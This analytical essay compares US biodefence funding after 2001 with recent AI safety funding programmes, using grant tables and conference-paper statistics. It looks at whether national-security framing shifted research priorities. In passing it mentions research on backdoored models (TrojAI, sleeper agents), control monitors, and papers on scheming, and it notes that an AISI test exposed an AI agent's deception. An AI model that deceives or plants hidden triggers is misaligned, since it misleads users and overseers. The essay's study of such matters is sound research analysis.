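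The signatories had also complained that researchers were leaving other subjects. NIAID did not deny that scientists were moving, and called this normal when a new field offers opportunities. Judging by its success rates, about a quarter of the applications it received in 2004 were for biodefence, which had made up under 3 percent of its grants four years earlier. Myers found that it is expensive to change what scientists work on, but biodefence funding was very large and some researchers barely had to change subject.

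Part of the change came from reclassifying existing projects. NIAID explained that it had paid for many anthrax and plague projects from general microbiology funds before 2003, when it moved them to the biodefence budget. It also defined biodefence broadly enough to cover more than 50 organisms, including influenza, *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis. NIAID's funding for tuberculosis research outside its own laboratories had risen by 105 percent since 2000, partly with biodefence money, although the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF 2005) reported that the signatories thought the field was among those that had lost out.

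In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, the journalist John Dudley Miller compared the two sides' data and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture". Another 77 scientists, who worked at the NIH, then joined the criticism, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

Better counts would not have settled whether biodefence deserved the money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) quotes a Washington Post editorial that accused the protesting scientists of failing to understand security officials' warnings about al-Qaeda. Microbiologists could judge the science, but few could check the intelligence behind those warnings.

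### Security rules and output per dollar

Congress also tightened the rules on "select agents", the listed microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the rules to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post. From 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register. After the anthrax letters, any laboratory that possessed one had to register, and its staff needed a security check. The law barred some people altogether, including most citizens of countries that the US considered sponsors of terrorism. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people to work with these agents.

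*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on two listed agents, anthrax and Ebola, before and after 2002 by counting papers, authors and collaborations between institutions. It excluded reviews and other papers that the rules did not affect, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium, for comparison. The study also included interviews with researchers.

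In both fields, scientists published more papers each year, new authors arrived, and more institutions worked together, but the number of papers per dollar fell. The figures below are Morse's, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
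| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and her colleagues reported a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research on listed agents. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so some of that rise probably had nothing to do with bioterrorism. Relative to *Klebsiella*, costs rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

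The researchers interviewed for the study, which Elizabeth Casman led, blamed the rules. Casman told the journalist Bob Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that paperwork had doubled the time some projects took and that research money was paying for guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for clearance to enter a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to begin training in a less secure one.

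Morse thinks the study can't separate the cost of the rules from other costs. Animal experiments in secure laboratories are expensive, and universities were charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. He co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he has a reason to defend them, but the objection is sound. NIAID was also asking for vaccines and drugs. A vaccine trial can cost a great deal and produce only one or two papers, so papers per dollar is a poor measure of that work.

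The results on collaboration were mixed. Research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions, which some people had feared, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that the US Army became much more collaborative. Joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased only for anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. Either the rules also discouraged people they did not cover, or something else caused the decrease.

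Authors also left research on the listed agents more quickly than before, while those studying *Klebsiella* did not. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. A funder that counts only new arrivals would miss these departures.

Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity laws. Morse, citing the arms control expert Jonathan Tucker, explains that German officials treated bioterrorism as part of the problem of infectious disease and relied on laws on the safe handling of microbes dating back to 1900. The American rules therefore resulted partly from treating the threat as a security matter, though Germany, unlike the United States, had not suffered a real attack.

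### When the threat lost urgency

No major bioterrorist attack followed. *The rise and fall of bioterrorism research* (The Lancet Infectious Diseases, 2012) reported that bioterrorism had by then disappeared from the programmes of scientific conferences. The journal's editors particularly criticised a $1.5 billion Defense Department initiative to develop treatments that would each work against many microbes. The initiative had put no new antibiotics into clinical trials, and the three drugs that did reach trials each targeted a single microbe. The editors thought the money would be well spent on reducing the harm these microbes already do in nature.

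*Biodefence research two decades on* (Long and Marzi, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. It lists advances in vaccines, diagnostic tests and disease surveillance, and argues that the benefits extended to the COVID-19 pandemic. Long and Marzi both work at NIAID, so they were judging their own institute's programme. The lack of an attack doesn't settle the dispute, because it could mean that officials exaggerated the threat, that the defences deterred someone or that the country was lucky.

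NIAID changed more slowly than the conference programmes. Its biodefence budget had almost stopped growing by 2006 but had not fallen. In January 2019, its website still described biodefence as a priority, and its work by then also covered radiation and chemical threats. An agency with new laboratories and a legal responsibility has good reasons to keep a programme after the original fear fades, which can protect useful research or prolong work that was a mistake to fund.

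The expansion may also have created risks. The FBI alleged that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist who killed himself as agents were about to arrest him (Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*). If the FBI was right, every additional laboratory gave more people the means to do the same.

Officials have also stopped research on biosecurity grounds. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology (2025) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants under a presidential order on the safety and security of biological research. The society said some of the suspended work had long been essential to public health.

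### Measuring the same shift in AI

Researchers could repeat much of this analysis for AI safety. They would need a list of all new awards over several years, sorted by what the projects do, and a comparison subject like *Klebsiella*. Research on how AI systems should learn people's preferences might work, since it has no obvious security use. If grants for that subject fell while total non-security funding stayed level, a security programme could have drawn attention away from the subject without taking money from non-security research.

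Project descriptions offer another measure. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) uses software to score how closely Estonian project descriptions matched various themes in each year from 2000 to 2019. After 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, the descriptions moved closer to dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses, but on average no closer to language about war itself. A search for military words would therefore have missed most of the change. As with AI grants, the texts cannot show whether the experiments changed too.

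Some of the biodefence results may not carry over to AI. The select agent rules cover living organisms, and also synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains. An AI researcher, however, can download an open-weight model and study how it deceives people without registering with anyone. A security programme in AI could therefore avoid most of the loss in output per dollar seen in biodefence, unless it added clearances or secrecy.

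Biodefence also had one dominant funder. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* reports that NIAID supported about 26 percent of the papers it covers from 1991 to 2021, and the Defense Department 3 percent. Companies developed drugs and vaccines largely for the government. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* describes federal purchase contracts worth more than $2 billion, which helped add 11 products to the national emergency stockpile.

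In AI, by contrast, companies sell to a large private market and employ many alignment researchers, and foundations fund others. A microbiologist whom NIAID turned down had few comparable alternatives. A fall in government grants for an alignment topic would therefore not mean that the topic had shrunk, and a useful count would have to include private funders.

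## What the programmes share and where they differ

Microbiologists could detect a shift in biodefence by counting one agency's grants. AI safety has many smaller funders, so detecting a similar shift there requires comparing them. The "left out" column lists subjects for which a funder has no known award or duty, although the funder may never have rejected them.

| Programme | Stated threat | Topics | Who judged | Co-funders | Left out | Money |
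|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Disruption of society and infrastructure | Work, health, law, privacy, interacting agents | Outside reviewers and a panel, then AISI | None known | Biological and chemical misuse | 20 grants awarded, up to £200,000 each |
| UK Challenge Fund | Threats to national security | Safeguards, control, alignment, resilience | AISI staff | None known | Unknown without a list of winners | £5 million offered |
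| Alignment Project | AI that endangers "collective security" | Theory, economics, safe design, evaluation | AISI staff, then outside experts and a board | Governments, companies and philanthropies | Misuse by people | Over £27 million awarded |
| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical attacks; adversaries' models | Its own tests | Its own staff | None known | Any explicit duty to study alignment | About $10 million a year, no grants |
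| AI Forge | AI too unreliable for military use | Interpretability, control, robustness | A Governing Council | Possibly the NSF | Effects on society | $40 million announced, no named winners |
| TrojAI | Backdoors planted by an enemy | Detection and removal | IARPA, with NIST scoring the detectors | None known | Deceptive goals learned by accident | Spent on research from 2020, total unknown |
| CIFAR's Canadian programme | Many, from bias to loss of control | Alignment, misinformation, dialects, courts | A council of mostly affiliated researchers | A development research agency, for one project | Biological weapons | About C$3.4 million for the first 20 projects |
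| Canadian and German grant to LawZero | Uncontrollable AI and foreign dependence | AI without goals of its own | The two governments | Earlier philanthropic and company donors | Rival approaches | Up to C$300 million promised |
| Coefficient Giving | Unintended goals; engineered pandemics | 21 technical areas; biosecurity | Its own staff | The NSF, for one programme | Nearly all cyber misuse | About $40 million planned for its 2025 AI call; over $260 million given for biosecurity |
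| AI Safety Fund | Dangers of the most advanced models | Biology, cyber-security, scheming, robustness | Unknown | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | Interpretability | Over $5 million awarded |

The programmes with the most explicit security justification have the least public information about their grants. The Challenge Fund and AI Forge have no known winners, and CAISI gives no grants. Most of the named grantees come from programmes with a mild security framing or none, so judging the effect of the framing by known awards could underestimate it. TrojAI is the main exception, since IARPA openly justified it on military grounds and published detailed results.

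### Comparing pairs of funders

Funders are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share topics, judges, sources of priorities and omissions. For these seven pairs there is at least some evidence:

| Pair | Topics | Judges | Origin of priorities | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and Coefficient Giving | Overlap on alignment and control | Redwood's head advises the UK fund; no evidence on reviewers | Both drew on Redwood's research | Differ on cyber misuse |
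| AISI and AI companies | Overlap on alignment | Some AISI staff came from the companies | AISI recommended company lists to applicants | No evidence |
| AISI and CIFAR | Partial overlap | No evidence of shared reviewers | Both governments relied on reports led by Bengio | Differ on bias and dialects |
| AISI and CAISI | Overlap on cyber and biological tests | No evidence | Both governments signed the Bletchley declaration | Differ on alignment |
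| DARPA and Coefficient Giving | Overlap on interpretability and control | No evidence | Companies helped DARPA; Coefficient Giving relied on its own staff | No evidence until DARPA names winners |
| IARPA and Coefficient Giving | Both chose backdoors, but for different tasks | No evidence | Academic papers in IARPA's case | Differ on detecting tampered models |
| Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund | Overlap on biology and scheming | No evidence | No evidence | Differ on interpretability and cyber-security |

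The programmes are hardest to compare on who judges proposals, because funders usually name their advisers but not their reviewers. They also do not publish the proposals they rejected, which would help show whether an omission was deliberate.

For some grants, the British and Canadian programmes made a single joint decision. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that belong to both the Canadian institute's research programme and the Alignment Project. Each can receive up to C$165,000 a year. Amii (2026), the national AI institute in Edmonton, reports that its fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang are among the four researchers. Both already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Adding the two programmes' projects together to estimate government support for alignment would count these four twice.

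The British and American governments may have reached similar conclusions separately. Transformer noted that the Alignment Project launched a week after the White House called for similar funding. A week is too short to assemble ten backers and a research agenda, so Britain can't have copied the American plan. Both governments could still have heard the same earlier arguments from researchers and companies.

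The UK AI Security Institute writes that support from government, industry, academia and philanthropy "reflects a growing global consensus" on the urgency of alignment. Several members of this coalition had already funded the same researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Four readings of the record

Governments may have relabelled their programmes without changing the research. The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants support this reading best. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited researchers "in any field" that May, almost nine months before the renaming. The UK AI Security Institute announced the winners under its new name. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists projects on training union workers to deal with AI risks and on how automation affects operators' skills.

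However, AISI designed that scheme under its old name. It opened the Challenge Fund after the renaming, so that fund would be a better test. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists broad priorities, but without a list of winners nobody can check how AISI applied them.

The Alignment Project is the best available evidence of what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to fund under its new name. Two advisers' reasons for supporting the work, given on AISI's page about the fund, show how a security rationale can leave the research unchanged. Shafi Goldwasser argues for provable guarantees because AI is an attractive target for attackers. Andrea Lincoln wants them because a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure from a training process that may exploit any gap in the rules. Only Goldwasser's reason involves a human adversary, but the same theorem could satisfy both advisers.

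The changes at CAISI are the strongest evidence that more than the labels changed, because its duties no longer include watermarking or seeking common rules with allies. However, comparing the two institutes before and after they were renamed cannot settle the question, because both were already doing security work under their old names.

More worryingly, security framing may have narrowed research towards misuse and measurement. CAISI is the best evidence for this too, because it tested a Chinese model's capabilities in detail but did not test whether the model deceives its users. However, the presidency had also changed, and the new administration might have narrowed the institute's work for political reasons regardless of how it framed the threat.

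The Alignment Project is the clearest exception to the national-security framing, since none of its six best-documented projects studies a risk that requires a human attacker. Security tests also sometimes revealed other problems, as when AISI's cyber tests exposed an agent's deception.

Security funders might also have brought a different and useful judgment about what to fund. TrojAI is the best evidence for this, because IARPA started work on backdoors well before "Sleeper Agents" was published, while Open Philanthropy gave low priority to detecting tampered models. The results partly support both funders, since TrojAI's detectors struggled with subtler triggers but alignment researchers can still use its blind tests.

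AI Forge is the strongest evidence against that interpretation, because think tanks had already proposed much of its research and AI companies helped choose the problems. DARPA added some requirements of its own, so the programme could still produce something new.

The remaining interpretation is that governments and philanthropists now mostly duplicate each other's funding. The strongest example is LawZero, which philanthropists backed before most of the governments did. Canada and Germany have promised so much money that the duplication would look much greater if programmes were weighted by funding rather than counted, but the two governments have not yet spent that money.

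AISI's cyber tests are the strongest evidence that governments and foundations are not duplicating each other's work, because the Paris Peace Forum found that foundations barely fund the subject.

These readings can all be partly right because they fit different programmes and different stages of a grant. For example, AISI's staff may use their own judgment to choose among proposals from applicants who learned what to propose from the companies' reading lists.

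### Six years of conference papers

Field-wide figures seem at first to support the idea that security framing narrowed research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats race, found that the share of safety papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. The share on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their goals, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

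The study covers 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. In a second pass with longer instructions, another version of the model kept only the papers in which safety or ethics was at least as important as any other goal, and assigned each a main topic. That left 2,182 safety papers. The paper counts below are calculated from the published shares.

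| Main topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 papers (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 (9%) | about 90 (7%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Researchers published about as many papers on agent foundations in 2025 as in 2020, while the rest of the field became nearly 40 times larger. The 2020 shares are also sensitive to small changes in the count, since a single paper made up 3 percent of that year's total.

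The group that grew to 60 percent is broader than its name suggests. Its "capability control" part consists entirely of papers on alignment training (training models to behave as intended). Those papers were 398 of the group's 1,206 over the six years, or a third. Much of the apparent move towards security is therefore a move towards practical alignment research on language models.

Silva's definition of safety probably also exaggerates the change. Silva counted research on attacks against language models as safety, but similar research on image classifiers as reliability. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore have entered the safety figures without changing field. For the same reason, the 18 percent for 2020 leaves out a lot of earlier work on robustness.

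Researchers already wrote far more about robustness than about misbehaving agents before governments set up AI safety institutes, some of which were later renamed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, selected from a search of two large research indexes in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which is a robustness problem. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI system would let people correct it.

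The renamings cannot be the main cause, because the number of safety papers in Silva's sample rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, before either institute changed its name. Many of the 2025 papers must also predate the renamings, since conferences take submissions months in advance. Silva links the change to large language models, because red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards all grew as companies released chatbots.

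To test the classification, a second language model labelled some of the papers again, and it put 85 percent of them in the same broad topic group as the original model had. When the two models disagreed on other labels, one of the researchers decided, and sided with the original model in 96 of 131 cases. The definition of safety matters more than these errors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition that included robustness and uncertainty in general. Of the 1,882 papers in Silva's sample that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's first pass classed only 27 percent as safety.

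Conference papers are also a poor record of what security funders paid for. Biological misuse is a priority for governments, foundations and companies, but only one of the 2,182 papers had it as a main topic. Two papers had control as a main topic, 11 had dangerous-capability evaluations, and 14 had scheming and deception. Researchers may have published in biology journals, preprints or company reports, which the sample doesn't cover, and AISI keeps some of its work on dual-use science secret.

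The trend is still a useful baseline for judging individual funders. If the Alignment Project had followed the field, 0.6 percent of its 60 projects, or less than half a project, would concern agent foundations. Van Roy's mathematical model of misalignment arguably belongs in that category, and Bergemann and Morris's work on incentives is close to it. This suggests that a fund run by a security institute leaned towards theory while the field as a whole moved away from it.

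### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

Funders can also miss a topic because it falls between two groups of researchers. People who study AI safety mostly ask what advanced systems might do, while those in AI ethics focus on discrimination, privacy and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. About 83 percent of the links between co-authors were within the same group, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two groups.

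When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of links between authors in the same group rose to almost 90 percent. A funder could therefore affect contact between the two groups with only a few grants. An institute that stopped funding a few of these authors because it no longer covered bias could unintentionally cut many links between the groups.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers from the two fields. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the results themselves. About 95 percent of the papers hardly engaged with it. In the 163 that did, they looked for subjects the two fields could usefully study together.

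Only six of those papers discussed whether many AI systems that are each safe alone are also safe together. Agents built from the same components might all fail at once, for example, or learn to collude. Other papers cover this topic, since safety researchers study collusion without ethics researchers, and Silva found 19 papers mainly on the safety of multiple agents. But few papers combine safety researchers' methods with what ethics researchers know about who gets hurt.

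Conflicts between safeguards are a second gap. Methods that make a language model less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups, and theorists have proved that a learning system is harder to build when it must be both private and robust than when it needs only one of those properties. Such conflicts involve both fields almost by definition. Yet none of the 59 papers that integrated the fields most closely dealt with robustness against attack, while about 20 percent of the papers that ignored the other field did.

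Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study how funding affects the divide, and they list this as an open question. Schmidt Sciences paid for part of Kasirzadeh's work, so at least one philanthropic funder has supported research on the divide.

### Research that no funder seems to support

A topic that is rare in conference papers may still have a funder. The table checks eight candidates against known awards.

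| Candidate | Closest known award | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI agents interacting | UK grants to King's College London, Leeds and Edinburgh | Funded |
| Safeguards that harm speakers of some dialects | CIFAR's network on Nigerian Pidgin | Funded in Canada |
| Learning from accidents with AI in use | UK grant to Carl Macrae at Nottingham | Thinly funded |
| Agent foundations | Van Roy's project in the Alignment Project | Thinly funded |
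| Conflicts between safeguards in general | The Pidgin network, which covers one kind of conflict | Apparently neglected |
| Deliberate abuse of AI by those who control it | UK grants on AI in public services and courts | Apparently neglected |
| Funders' influence on safety research | None known | Apparently neglected |
| AI welfare, or whether AI systems can themselves be harmed | None known | Apparently neglected |

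The UK AI Security Institute had already funded work that researchers on both sides rarely publish. According to the institute, Macrae won a grant to develop ways of investigating accidents with AI in use and learning from them. These accidents had looked especially promising as a neglected topic, because Silva found that only 0.8 percent of safety papers drew on deployed systems and 0.4 percent on audits. Three of the other 19 UK grants concern how AI agents compete or cooperate.

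Conflicts between safeguards are probably the most practical of the neglected topics. One of the UK's systemic grants went to Imperial College for a system that keeps data confidential while a model processes it. Control researchers want monitors that read what a model is doing to catch misbehaviour. If the confidential system also hides the data from the monitor, both projects could succeed and still be unsafe in combination. Funders usually judge proposals one at a time, so nobody has to check whether two projects conflict.

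Deliberate abuse by governments or AI companies counts as misuse under the ordinary definition, but security programmes normally focus on misuse by others. The UK awards that come closest to addressing such abuse help public bodies use AI well. Their design presumes that those bodies mean well, which is reasonable for a local council but leaves out a government that wants AI to monitor its opponents. Ethics researchers at these conferences have also given the subject little attention. Only 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva's sample were mainly about surveillance and policing. A foundation with no government or company money would be the natural funder for work on this kind of abuse.

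Funders have a reason to avoid studies of their own influence, since the findings might embarrass them. CIFAR came closest to supporting one when it invited scholars to examine the history of ideas about safety, but none of the eight projects it chose appears to study funding.

AI welfare is the weakest candidate. Silva found only one paper on it, but funders may have considered the subject and judged it too speculative or outside their remit. Private donors may also support it outside these programmes. A comparison with all 60 Alignment Project awards could rule out some of the other candidates too.

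### Separating the framing from better models

Models became much better at cyber-attacks while governments were adopting the language of security. A rise in cyber research could be a response to either. The simplest way to tell them apart is to compare a funder that adopted the security framing with one that did not, over the same years, since both faced the same models:

effect of framing = change at the security funder − change at the other funder

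As an invented example, suppose cyber projects rise from 10 to 30 percent of grants at the security funder and from 10 to 22 percent at the other. The other funder's 12-point rise is a rough estimate of the effect of better models, which leaves 8 points of the security funder's 20-point rise to attribute to the framing.

Canada is a weak comparison for Britain, even though its institute kept "safety" in its name. CIFAR announced its first grants four months after AISI's renaming, so there are no earlier Canadian grants to compare, and the two countries now share some projects. The numbers are also too small, since with 60 grants in each of the four groups, that 8-point difference would have a standard error of nearly 10 points.

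An experiment with reviewers would avoid most of these problems. AISI could send each of the 101 proposals it shortlisted for the Alignment Project to two new sets of reviewers. One set would get criteria that mention national security, and the other would get the same criteria with that mention removed. The proposals, available models and budget would be identical, so any consistent difference between the rankings would come from the framing.

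This would measure only the effect on selection. Framing may matter more earlier, when researchers decide whether to apply and what to propose. To measure that influence, a funder could send two versions of its next call to different, randomly chosen university departments and compare the proposals. Both versions would have the same money and rules but give different reasons for the research.
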